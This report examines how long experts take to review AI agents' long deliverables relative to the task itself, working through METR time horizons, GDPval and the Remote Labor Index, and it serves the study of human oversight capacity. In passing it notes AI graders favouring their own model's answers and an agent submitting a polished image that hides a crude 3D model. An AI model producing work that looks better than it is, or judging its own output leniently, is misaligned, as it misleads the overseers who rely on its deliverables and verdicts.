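# How long experts take to review long AI agent work, compared with the task itself

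## What the review-to-task ratio compares and how each time is measured

The review-to-task ratio is the time an expert spends judging whether an AI agent's work is good, divided by the time a qualified person would need to do the task without AI. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a file system. Agents now write software, build spreadsheets and draft reports, often on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer. A computer can check some of this work, but an expert has to open the files and judge the rest.

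METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known measure of how long agents' tasks have become. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a rough estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. METR's update of November 2026 added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Half of the attempts at tasks at the horizon fail, and a person has to sort the failures from the successes when no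 program can.

### Why some work needs an expert's verdict

METR's software tasks mostly avoid the problem because each comes with a scoring program. METR has also tried tasks without one. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. A program probably could not have made that judgement.

Ordinary commercial work has the same difficulty. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on freelance projects such as animation and architecture. They first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. They then asked trained evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Graders for *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues,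 2025), often weighed structure, style and relevance as well as correctness.

How long such a verdict takes matters for the study of human oversight of AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers could widen the gap by producing more experiments, code and decisions per week for people to review, or narrow it by freeing human researchers' time for reviewing. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is larger, and they propose that companies use software to track how many hours their researchers spend on oversight.

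*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that software reviewing capacity does not grow just because agents produce more patches. A company with twenty reviewers cannot tell whether that is enough until it knows how long one review takes.

### Episodes, artifacts and the two times

An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the finished output. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, uses the word in much the same way and counts attempts that fail or run out of time. It distinguishes an episode from a session, which is a continuous period of interaction with an agent and may contain several episodes or none.

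The artifact, or deliverable, is what the agent hands over at the end, such as a code change, a report or a 3D model. The trace is the step-by-step record of what the agent did. An expert may judge the artifact alone or read the trace as well, and this choice can change the review time a great deal, because a one-page memo can have hundreds of steps behind it.

Task time (H) is how long a qualified person needs to do the task without AI, normally including the time they spend checking their own work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which collects expert times on GDPval tasks, divides the unaided expert's work into reading the prompt, using the source files, carrying out the task and verifying the result.

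Review time, written R, is the active working time that an expert spends judging one episode. Time in a queue does not count. The review-to-task ratio is then

R / H.

A ratio of 0.25 means that reviewing the work takes a quarter as long as doing it, so one reviewer can keep up with the output of four people. The averages in GDPval give a ratio of about 0.27.

Fix time is a separate measure of how long an expert would need to bring the agent's output up to a usable standard. An accountant might see within ten minutes that a cash-flow model double-counts a loan, then need a day to rebuild the model. Studies of people working with AI often record a single total for setting up, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting. Calculating R requires a finer breakdown.

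### Clocks for task time

The easiest way to estimate H is to ask someone. In GDPval, the experts who submitted tasks reported how long the work takes in real life, and other professionals in the occupation checked and corrected the figures. Patwardhan and colleagues accept that the times could still be too high or too low. People recalling a finished job probably forget some of the false starts, which would make H too short and the ratio too high. But people can also pad their estimates, and there is no general correction.

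Timing people while they work avoids having to guess how long a task took, but researchers must still choose which attempts to count and how to average them. For METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. They kept only the successful attempts and took the geometric mean of their times. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. David Rein, one of the researchers, said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take far longer than others, and METR did not want them to dominate the figure. The geometric mean is sensible for measuring difficulty, but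 it is too low for estimating what it would cost to pay both engineers.

Leaving out failed attempts, as METR does, also tends to understate H and overstate the ratio. On the study's longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so H excludes the time spent on nearly half of them. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

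A larger uncertainty is whose time counts. Rein says the people timed should be those who would naturally do such work, with a reasonable amount of expertise. Even within that group, times can vary enormously. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Suppose a maintainer needs one hour for a fix and half an hour to review an agent's version of it. For the same review, the ratio is 0.5 using the maintainer's task time and between 0.1 and 0.03 using the contractors'. A ratio is easiest to interpret when the same kind of person supplies both times, but studies often do not meet this condition.

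Many supposedly timed task lengths are also estimates. Kwa and colleagues had no human attempts for 21 of 169 tasks and used researchers' judgments instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's later set of 228 tasks uses an expert's estimate for 29 percent. This matters most for long tasks, which Cotra, writing as a METR employee, says more often have guessed completion times than measured ones. They often go untimed because of the cost. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take over 3,200 specialist hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

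Freelance projects allow another way to measure H, because someone has already done the job and usually sold it. Mazeika and colleagues asked the professional behind each project how long it took and what it cost. This ties H to real work and makes it practical to include tasks of 100 hours. But the professionals report their time after the fact, sometimes years later, and faulty memory could make H too long or too short. Their totals may also include changes the client requested along the way, which an agent working from a finished brief never faces. That would make H too long and the ratio too low.

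Some sources give only the agent's running time, which is no substitute for task time. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work, the median agent run took between 7 and 12 minutes, while auditors' estimated times for the same tasks ranged from 2 to 12 hours. If an auditor spent half an hour reviewing a seven-hour task, the review-to-task ratio would be 0.07. Dividing the review time by a ten-minute agent run instead would give 3.

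The agent's running time affects the size of the review queue, and a large backlog can build up even when the ratio is well below 1. An agent that needs ten minutes for each seven-hour task finishes 48 tasks in eight hours of continuous work, worth 336 hours of task time. At a ratio of 0.25, reviewing them all takes 84 hours, which would occupy more than ten reviewers for a full eight-hour day.

### Clocks for review time

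Monitoring software gives the most direct measure of review time (R). Patwardhan and colleagues took their review times from the graders' software and averaged only each expert's first grading of a given question. A first review includes getting to know the brief and the reference files, so the average suits a one-off job but is too high for a reviewer who sees ten attempts at the same task. Such software can also overcount when a grader leaves the window open over lunch, and undercount when the grader checks a calculation somewhere else.

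Self-reported times are easier to collect but less reliable. People round to the nearest quarter or half hour, which can be a large error for a twelve-minute review. They may also be poor judges of their own working time. In AXRP's interview, host Daniel Filan mentions a METR study in which open-source developers were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them. The direction of the error is hard to predict.

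Other studies set a limit on review time, which can exceed the time reviewers actually take. Mazeika and colleagues gave evaluators at most 20 minutes to decide whether an agent had completed a project, and the evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. Using the limit instead of the measured time would inflate the ratio by about 75 percent.

A time limit on review can also lower R, since a reviewer who needs an hour has to stop early or rush. Mazeika and colleagues considered 20 minutes ample for most of the work they saw, but they expect evaluators to agree less as agents' deliverables become more complex, and suggest longer evaluations and more experienced evaluators. Because the agents they evaluated mostly failed, the review time they measured may be too short for better agents.

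Elapsed time on a platform is the worst of the common measures of review time. A pull request, which is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers accept or send back, might arrive on Monday morning and be approved on Thursday morning. The platform records 72 hours, but the maintainer may have spent forty minutes on it. Elapsed time almost always overstates R, by an amount that depends on how busy the maintainers were, so no fixed discount can correct it. *Joules-to-GDP* uses a better method for the related problem of experts working with AI, separately recording the expert's active time, the time spent waiting for the AI, and the total.

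Even an accurately measured review time may be shorter than a sound verdict required. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the temptation to approve work without fully reviewing it, because reading every changed branch of the code, running the tests and comparing the result with the task takes far more effort than clicking "approve". A low R may mean that the work was easy to judge, or that the reviewer skimmed it. Review times therefore need to be accompanied by a measure of verdict quality. The usual one is grader agreement, how often two experts who judge the same work reach the same verdict.

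### Why the way of averaging matters

Suppose that an expert reviews three episodes, with these invented times:

| Task time (hours) | Review time (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.10 |
| **Total: 36** | **Total: 5** | |

Total review time divided by total task time is 5/36, or 0.14. The mean of the three ratios is (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10)/3, or 0.30. Both calculations are correct, but the second result is more than twice the first.

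The two figures differ because they weight tasks differently. The mean of the ratios gives the one-hour task the same weight as the 30-hour task, while the ratio of totals weights each task by its length, so the 30-hour task gets 30/36 of the weight. The ratio of totals is therefore lower whenever long tasks have lower ratios than short ones, as in this example.

Which one to use depends on the purpose. A manager who has to staff the review of all three episodes needs the ratio of totals, because multiplying 0.14 by the 36 hours of task time gives the five hours of reviewing, whereas the mean of the ratios, 0.30, would give almost eleven. The mean of the ratios is better for judging how heavy reviewing is for a typical task, whatever its length. The geometric mean of the three ratios is 0.25. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends that studies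 report which summary they use and which tasks and workers it covers.

Readers can seldom choose between the ratio of totals and the mean of the per-task ratios when working from published figures. If a study reports only an average review time and an average task time, readers can compute only the ratio of totals, and only if both averages cover the same tasks with the same weights. To compute the mean of the ratios, they need both times for each task.

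## Office deliverables in GDPval

GDPval, the benchmark of office work that OpenAI released in September 2025, is one of the few studies with both a task time and a measured review time. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average task at 404 minutes for a professional working without AI and the average review of an AI model's attempt at 109 minutes, a review-to-task ratio of 0.27. At median US wages, the task costs $361 and the review costs $86, a ratio of 0.24. Both ratios come from averages across very different jobs, so they may not hold for a typical task.

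### How the experts graded

The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those that are mostly digital work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists lawyers, software developers, mechanical engineers, concierges, order clerks and private detectives among them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the times and costs above refer to this public set.

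Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a deliverable such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a slide deck. The professional's own version serves as the standard. Graders from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables from best to worst and wrote a detailed justification, a method called pairwise comparison.

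Graders were not told which deliverable came from an AI model. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that style could give it away, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. For the main results, seven models each attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

### What the 109 minutes include

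The 109 minutes, recorded by monitoring software, cover only each expert's first grading of a question, when the request and files were still unfamiliar. GDPval's graders probably also graded the same task many times, since seven models with three attempts each make 21 AI deliverables per task.

Patwardhan and colleagues give no separate time for repeat gradings. They write only that a comparison took "over an hour" on average, which could mean 65 minutes or 109. If the average across all gradings were 60 minutes, the ratio would be 0.15. Familiarity could therefore reduce review time by anywhere from nothing to almost half.

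A grader also had to read at least two deliverables in those 109 minutes, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work in an office usually has one. If a grader compared two deliverables that took equally long to judge, reviewing only one would have taken between about 55 minutes, if understanding the request and files took no time, and almost the full 109, if it took nearly all of the time. The ratio of review time to task time for a single deliverable would then be between 0.13 and 0.27, and the lower end would drop further if graders often ranked three or more.

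But having a second deliverable also makes grading easier, because a grader who has just read a competent sales forecast can quickly spot what is missing from another one. An office reviewer has no finished version to compare with and must work out what a good answer would look like. It is unclear how much this offsets the extra reading.

The working conditions could have lengthened or shortened the review time. Writing detailed justifications takes longer than simply accepting or rejecting a deliverable, as a manager might. But Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's staff monitored how long the work took and occasionally offered bonuses for throughput, subject to quality checks.

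The requests were also clearer than many real ones. Experts rated 89 percent of them as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. When a request is vague, the reviewer first has to work out what the client wanted. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse on shortened requests that left out context, but they report no review times for that experiment.

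### Two averages for the task time

The task writers reported the 404 minutes and others in the occupation checked the figure, but the work was not timed. The real job may have included some hours of finding out what the client needed, which a complete written request makes unnecessary. If the writers counted those hours, the task time is too long and the ratio of review time to task time is too low.

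A bigger problem is that the paper gives two different average times for the same 220 tasks. One is 404 minutes, but the table of task characteristics gives 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. Using the longer time lowers the ratio to 109/569, or 0.19.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the costs make it more puzzling. The average task is worth $398 in the table, only $37 more than the $361 in the cost analysis, although it takes 2.8 hours longer. At the $54 an hour implied by the cost analysis, those extra hours would be worth about $150. The two averages therefore probably include different tasks or weight them differently. Until the difference is explained, it is safer to quote a range of 0.19 to 0.27 than either figure alone.

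The same table gives a median task time of 5 hours. The mean is higher, pulled up by long tasks, the longest of which takes 100 hours. Dividing the 109 minutes by the median gives 0.36, but this mixes a mean with a median and would describe a five-hour task only if its review took the average time. For the shortest quarter of tasks, which take 2.4 hours or less, a 109-minute review would take at least three-quarters as long as the task. Graders presumably spent less time on those, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not break review time down by task length. If review time grows more slowly than task time, the ratio for a typical GDPval task is higher than 0.27, because 0.27 is a ratio of totals, which gives long tasks the most weight.

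### Why the cost ratio is lower

Patwardhan and colleagues priced both the task and the review at the occupation's median wage. If reviewing took the same share of task time in every occupation, the wages would cancel out and the cost ratio would equal the time ratio. But the cost ratio is 0.24 and the time ratio is 0.27. If both averages cover the same tasks, reviewing must take a smaller share of task time in better-paid occupations.

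This matters because agents may do most of their work in a few well-paid fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP. They expect AI's effects to be very uneven across the economy, and their benchmark leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields such as chip design, finance and law. If they are right, an average that includes as many tasks from concierges as from lawyers probably overstates the ratio for the work that companies most want agents to do.

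Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages also understate the cost of experienced experts. This doesn't affect the cost ratio if the reviewer and the person doing the task earn the same. In many offices, though, a senior employee checks a junior employee's work. If the reviewer earned twice as much, the cost ratio would be 0.48.

### How often two graders agree

Agreement between two experts who graded the same deliverable averaged 71 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had flipped coins to choose between "better" and "worse". A grade is 1 if the expert prefers the AI's deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two grades, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement.

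One review is therefore weak evidence when the deliverables are close in quality, so GDPval used three graders. If each needs 109 minutes, the three reviews total 327 minutes, or 81% of the task time. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose deliverables were easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, a reliable verdict will probably need more graders, longer reviews or both.

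OpenAI also built an automated grader, an AI model that picks the better of two deliverables using the request, the files and a rubric (a written list of criteria). It agreed with the human experts 66 percent of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. But it agreed with them less often when grading work by OpenAI's more capable models. The grader runs on GPT-5, and earlier research has found that models often favour their own answers.

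OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable by the automated grader, for example because judging them requires internet access. Using the grader still requires experts, since one expert writes each rubric and another from the relevant occupation reviews it. In 2025 OpenAI described the grader as less reliable than experts and did not use it to replace them.

### When trying the model first saves time

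OpenAI's announcement of GDPval put frontier models at roughly 100 times the speed of experts and a hundredth of the cost, while noting that these figures leave out human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens when someone has to check the result. In their "try once, then fix it" scenario, an expert gives the task to a model, reviews the deliverable and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough. The expected time is

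M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's running time, R the review time, H the task time and w the model's win rate, the share of its deliverables that graders prefer to the professional's. The expert pays M and R every time, and pays H only when the model loses.

Without the model, the task takes H. Trying the model first saves time only if

M + R + (1 − w)H < H.

Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives

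w > (M + R)/H.

Models run for only a few minutes, so the running time M barely affects the break-even win rate, which is close to the ratio of review time to task time. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals, so it took about 4.5 minutes per task. Its break-even win rate is (4.5 + 109)/404, or 0.28.

The published results fit this rule. The win rates and speed-ups in the table below come from Patwardhan and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from their averages. A speed-up below 1 means that work takes longer with the model than without it.

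| Model | Win rate | Break-even win rate | Expected time (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 27.3% | 464 | 0.87x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 27.5% | 398 | 1.02x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 27.6% | 373 | 1.08x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 360 | 1.12x |

An expert who tried GPT-4o first would have lost an hour per task on average. Trying o4-mini, which was just above the threshold, would have saved six minutes. GPT-5 would have saved 44 minutes, a much smaller gain than the 90-fold speed-up without review.

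Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. The break-even win rate stays the same, because each new attempt takes M + R and has a chance w of saving H. GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.39. They think this estimate is too pessimistic, since an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review faster with practice. But it may also be too optimistic, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

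The single-attempt results have a similar weakness. Putting the overall averages into the formula reproduces the published speed-ups to two decimal places, so the calculation apparently uses the same win rate for tasks of every length. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so the tasks an expert has to redo are longer than average.

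An invented example with two tasks shows how much using averages can change the result. One task takes 2 hours and the model wins 50 percent of the time, while the other takes 12 hours and the model wins 28 percent of the time. The average task time is 7 hours and the average win rate is 39 percent, the same as GPT-5's. Suppose running the model and reviewing its work together take 2 hours on average. The formula with averages then gives an expected time of 6.3 hours and a speed-up of 1.12. Calculating the time for each task separately and then averaging gives 6.8 hours and a speed-up of only 1.03.

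Other assumptions in the formula are unfavorable to the model. The formula counts a deliverable as a failure unless the grader prefers it to an experienced professional's work, a stricter standard than most employers apply. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only those deliverables were unusable, at most 18 percent of GPT-5's work would need redoing, and the speed-up would be about 2.2.

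The "fix it" formula also adds the full task time for every failure, as if the expert redid the task from scratch. Correcting two wrong formulas in a spreadsheet takes much less time than rebuilding it. If the average repair took half of the task time, GPT-5's expected total would fall from 360 minutes to 237. GDPval has no measurements of repair time, so the true total is unknown.

Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they include no time for reviewing the professional's work, although supervisors often check that too. If such a review also took 109 minutes, the human route would take 513 minutes and the break-even win rate would drop to 0.22.

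They also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 3 percent of GPT-5's failures were of this kind, or nearly 2 percent of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, about one deliverable in 550 would do serious damage. An average loss of $30,000 per missed mistake would then cancel the roughly $54 per task that GPT-5 saved by the same formula. In medicine or law, a single mistake can easily cost more.

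### GDPval in late 2026

The 2025 win rates are now out of date. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was winning or tying 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6 percent. These scores include ties, so they are not directly comparable with the win rates in the table above.

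OpenAI has since given the benchmark less prominence. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra contained no GDPval score, as EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. The company's economists still use it. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which they published on December 2, compares GDPval gains with the growth in business use of OpenAI's strongest models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), so improvement on the benchmark accounts for only a small part of the differences in use.

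Later versions of GDPval have not added new grading times. Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, repeats the 404 and 109 minutes. GDPval-AA, an outside version by the firm Artificial Analysis, uses an AI model as the judge, so it has no expert review time. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a June 2026 update that set professionals' work at about 1,000 points on an Elo scale, a rating based on head-to-head results as in chess. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GDPval-AA among the firm's additional evaluations, not in its main index.

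The lack of new times matters because review takes up a much larger share of the total now that models usually succeed. With GPT-5, the 109 minutes of review made up 30 percent of the expected total. If an employer accepts ties and GPT-5.5 runs for as long as GPT-5 did, the expected total is about 175 minutes, and review makes up 62 percent of it. If an expert still spent 109 minutes checking each deliverable, even a model that ran instantly and never failed would give a speed-up of only 3.7 times (404/109).

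The 109-minute review time may no longer be accurate. Many of the faults graders found in 2025 were easy to see, such as missing files, missing sections or broken formatting. Graders cited factual errors in only about 2 percent of GPT-5's deliverables. Current models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so reviewers would spend less time describing them, but they would still have to check the figures and sources to find the remaining errors.

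## Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has a far lower review-to-task ratio than GDPval's 0.27, although its tasks take longer. Mazeika and colleagues report that freelancers took an average of 28.9 hours per project and that evaluators took 11.4 minutes to judge an agent's attempt. That gives a ratio of 0.0066, so one evaluator could keep up with the output of about 150 freelancers. But nearly all the attempts they timed failed, and agents have since become much better.

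The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released the benchmark in October 2025. Its 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Most are past jobs that freelancers sold to the researchers as samples. The average price was $632.60 and the median was $200. A few projects took more than 100 hours, which raised the average time well above the median of 11.5 hours.

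*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the public examples. Freelancers reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, 30 on an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain", and 22 on renderings of an apartment's interior. Brand and Burnham find that the reported times correlate well with what clients paid, which makes the times more believable.

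### How evaluators reach a verdict

An evaluator first reads the client's brief and looks through the input files and the human deliverable, which is the version the freelancer made. The evaluator then opens the agent's files in a web viewer that can display dozens of formats, including spreadsheets, videos and architectural models, and examines them until confident of a verdict. There are three possible verdicts:

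1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the human deliverable.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better than the human deliverable.

The evaluator also writes a justification. Verdicts 2 and 3 both count towards the automation rate, the share of projects that an agent completes.

Mazeika and colleagues used both trained evaluators and subject experts, so the person judging an architectural plan was not necessarily an architect. They used videos and documents to train evaluators to think like the client and to forgive small flaws if the freelancer's version had similar ones. Brand and Burnham still think too little is known about how evaluators make the comparisons, and in particular about what keeps them from judging by superficial characteristics. Superficial judgments are a bigger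 worry when an evaluator has 20 minutes to judge 60 hours of work.

Several evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Each project gets three evaluations according to the paper's main text, but two or three according to its appendix. For comparisons between two agents, the appendix describes a third evaluation only when the first two disagree. Mazeika and colleagues then checked every deliverable the evaluators had accepted.

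### Why they gave up rubrics

Rubrics had not measured professional quality well, especially in design. The Remote Labor Index replaced them with a single overall verdict, modeled on how experts review papers and grant applications.

An overall verdict also takes less time than a rubric, mainly when the work is rejected. With a rubric, the grader has to mark every line, even for a hopeless deliverable. Evaluators giving an overall verdict can go straight to the worst problem, and they were told to stop early and fail the project if they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Accepting a deliverable takes more checking, since any of the files could contain such a flaw.

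### The ratio from the published times

The result depends on how many evaluations count as the review and on which task time goes underneath.

| Review time counted | Minutes | Ratio to mean task time (28.9 hours) | Ratio to median task time (11.5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 11.4 | 0.0066 | 0.017 |
| Two evaluations | 22.8 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Three evaluations | 34.2 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
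| One evaluation at the time limit | 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 |

Mazeika and colleagues do not explain how they recorded the minutes, and they do not include the time they spent checking accepted work. The last column again mixes a mean with a median, so its figures are valid only if review time does not vary with project length.

If review time is the same for every project, the mean of the per-project ratios can also be estimated. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, describes the task times as log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The mean of 1/(task time) is then the mean task time divided by the square of the median, or 28.9/11.5² = 0.22 per hour. Multiplying this by the review time of 11.4 minutes, or 0.19 hours, gives a mean ratio of about 0.04, which is six times the ratio of totals but still far below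 GDPval's figure.

When review takes much less time than the task, even an agent that rarely succeeds can be worth trying. Ignoring the agent's running time, the break-even rule used for GDPval implies that trying an agent first saves time if it succeeds on more than 0.7 percent of projects with one evaluation per project, or 2 percent with three. Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed 2.5 percent. But those projects made up only 1.2 percent of the total price, so they were probably shorter than average, and trying Manus first would no longer save time with three evaluations.

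### How the designers' choices affect the ratio

Mazeika and colleagues chose the 20-minute limit after preliminary tests, and a few evaluations ran over it.

A limit like this makes the ratio depend on the length of the project. Twenty minutes is 17 percent of a two-hour job but only 0.6 percent of the 60-hour earbud project. Longer projects will therefore seem to need less review time relative to their length, whether or not 20 minutes is enough to judge them properly. If the limit had been two hours, some evaluators would probably have spent longer, opening more files and looking for subtler faults.

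Since the average was well below 20 minutes, the limit probably cut few evaluations short. The choice of projects may have mattered more. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators could not judge on the spot, such as search-engine optimisation, and work that would not display in a web viewer, such as back-end software. They allowed projects that take a long time to evaluate if an evaluator could finish in one sitting, but the remaining projects are mostly things to look at or listen to. A one-minute animation that took a week to draw takes a minute to watch, while a set of accounts that took a week to prepare could take hours to check. The ratio of 0.0066 is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to review accounts.

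### Are obvious failures quick to reject?

Mazeika and colleagues attribute the short evaluations to glaring errors and expect evaluation to take longer as agents improve. They analyzed about 400 evaluations and found corrupted files in 17.6 percent of deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7 percent. Some had both problems, so between 36 and 53 percent had at least one. An evaluator can quickly notice an empty file, or a video that lasts eight seconds when the client asked for eight minutes.

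The Remote Labor Index does not report separate review times for accepted and rejected work, which would allow a direct comparison. But the six agents completed an average of only about 1.8 percent of projects, so the overall average review time almost entirely reflects rejected work. Even if every accepted deliverable took the full 20 minutes to review, the rejected ones would still have averaged 11.2 minutes. That is short compared with the 28.9 hours for the task itself, but long enough for more than a quick look.

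Evaluators probably spend much of the review time understanding the project. They also compared pairs of agents' deliverables for the same project, with the human version as a reference. This took 17.4 minutes on average, six minutes longer than reviewing one AI deliverable. If the first deliverable also took six minutes, the remaining 5.4 minutes went to the brief, the input files, the human version and the written justification. This split is rough because the paired comparison asked two questions and had a 30-minute limit. Still, it suggests that someone who already knew the project could reject a bad attempt in about half the time.

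The evaluators agreed on 94.4 percent of verdicts, compared with 71 percent in GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each independently accepted 3 percent of deliverables at random would agree 94.2 percent of the time.

The evidence that the rejections were sound is better. Two of the paper's authors re-examined one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, more than twice the best agent's score. In the paired comparisons, where evaluators could prefer either deliverable or call a tie, they agreed with each other 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9 percent of cases. Evaluators could evidently tell better work from worse, but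 so few deliverables passed in 2025 that the study shows little about how reliably they recognise acceptable work.

### Grading as more work passes

Agents' scores have risen quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent. Early reports, including Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before it could finish. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, according to Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent.

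The July update says the benchmark "grows more expensive to score" but gives no new evaluation times. The extra expense could come from longer reviews or just from testing more agents. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, describes the same procedure as in 2025, with three evaluators and the same three verdicts. It also repeats the 94.4 percent agreement figure, which dates from when almost all agent work failed. Scale Labs says grading takes enough time and money to make it difficult to test new agents often. At 11.4 minutes per evaluation, two or three evaluations of all 240 projects take 91 to 137 hours per agent.

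The published examples suggest that judging the work accurately now takes longer. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, but an evaluator would have to open the model to see that. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, and only closer inspection showed that its prongs were unprofessional.

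A change in how the agents work probably also makes their deliverables harder to evaluate. In the July tests, a second AI agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This should remove many of the missing files and broken formats that had made deliverables easy to reject, leaving evaluators with the faults the critic missed.

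The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an automated grader that opened the deliverables in real applications. The researchers adjusted its threshold to match the human verdicts on four earlier agents, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3 percent. The grader was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work (nearly three times the human figure) and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's (more than twice). It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center attributes the errors to the grader's weak command of professional software and concludes that human evaluation remains necessary.

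How much longer reviews could become depends mainly on how long reviewers take to accept good work, and nobody has published that figure. The table below uses three hypothetical times for accepting a deliverable and keeps the time for rejecting one at 11 minutes.

| Time to accept a deliverable | Average review at 2.5% accepted | At 15.8% | At 41.3% | Ratio at 41.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 11 minutes | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.008 |
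| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 31 minutes | 0.018 |
| 2 hours | 14 minutes | 28 minutes | 56 minutes | 0.032 |

Even if accepting a deliverable took two hours, one evaluation would take only about 3 percent as long as the average project. The figure could be higher, because work that narrowly fails may need as much inspection as work that passes. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as projects got longer, so evaluators will probably have to inspect good attempts at 60-hour projects as well as at short ones.

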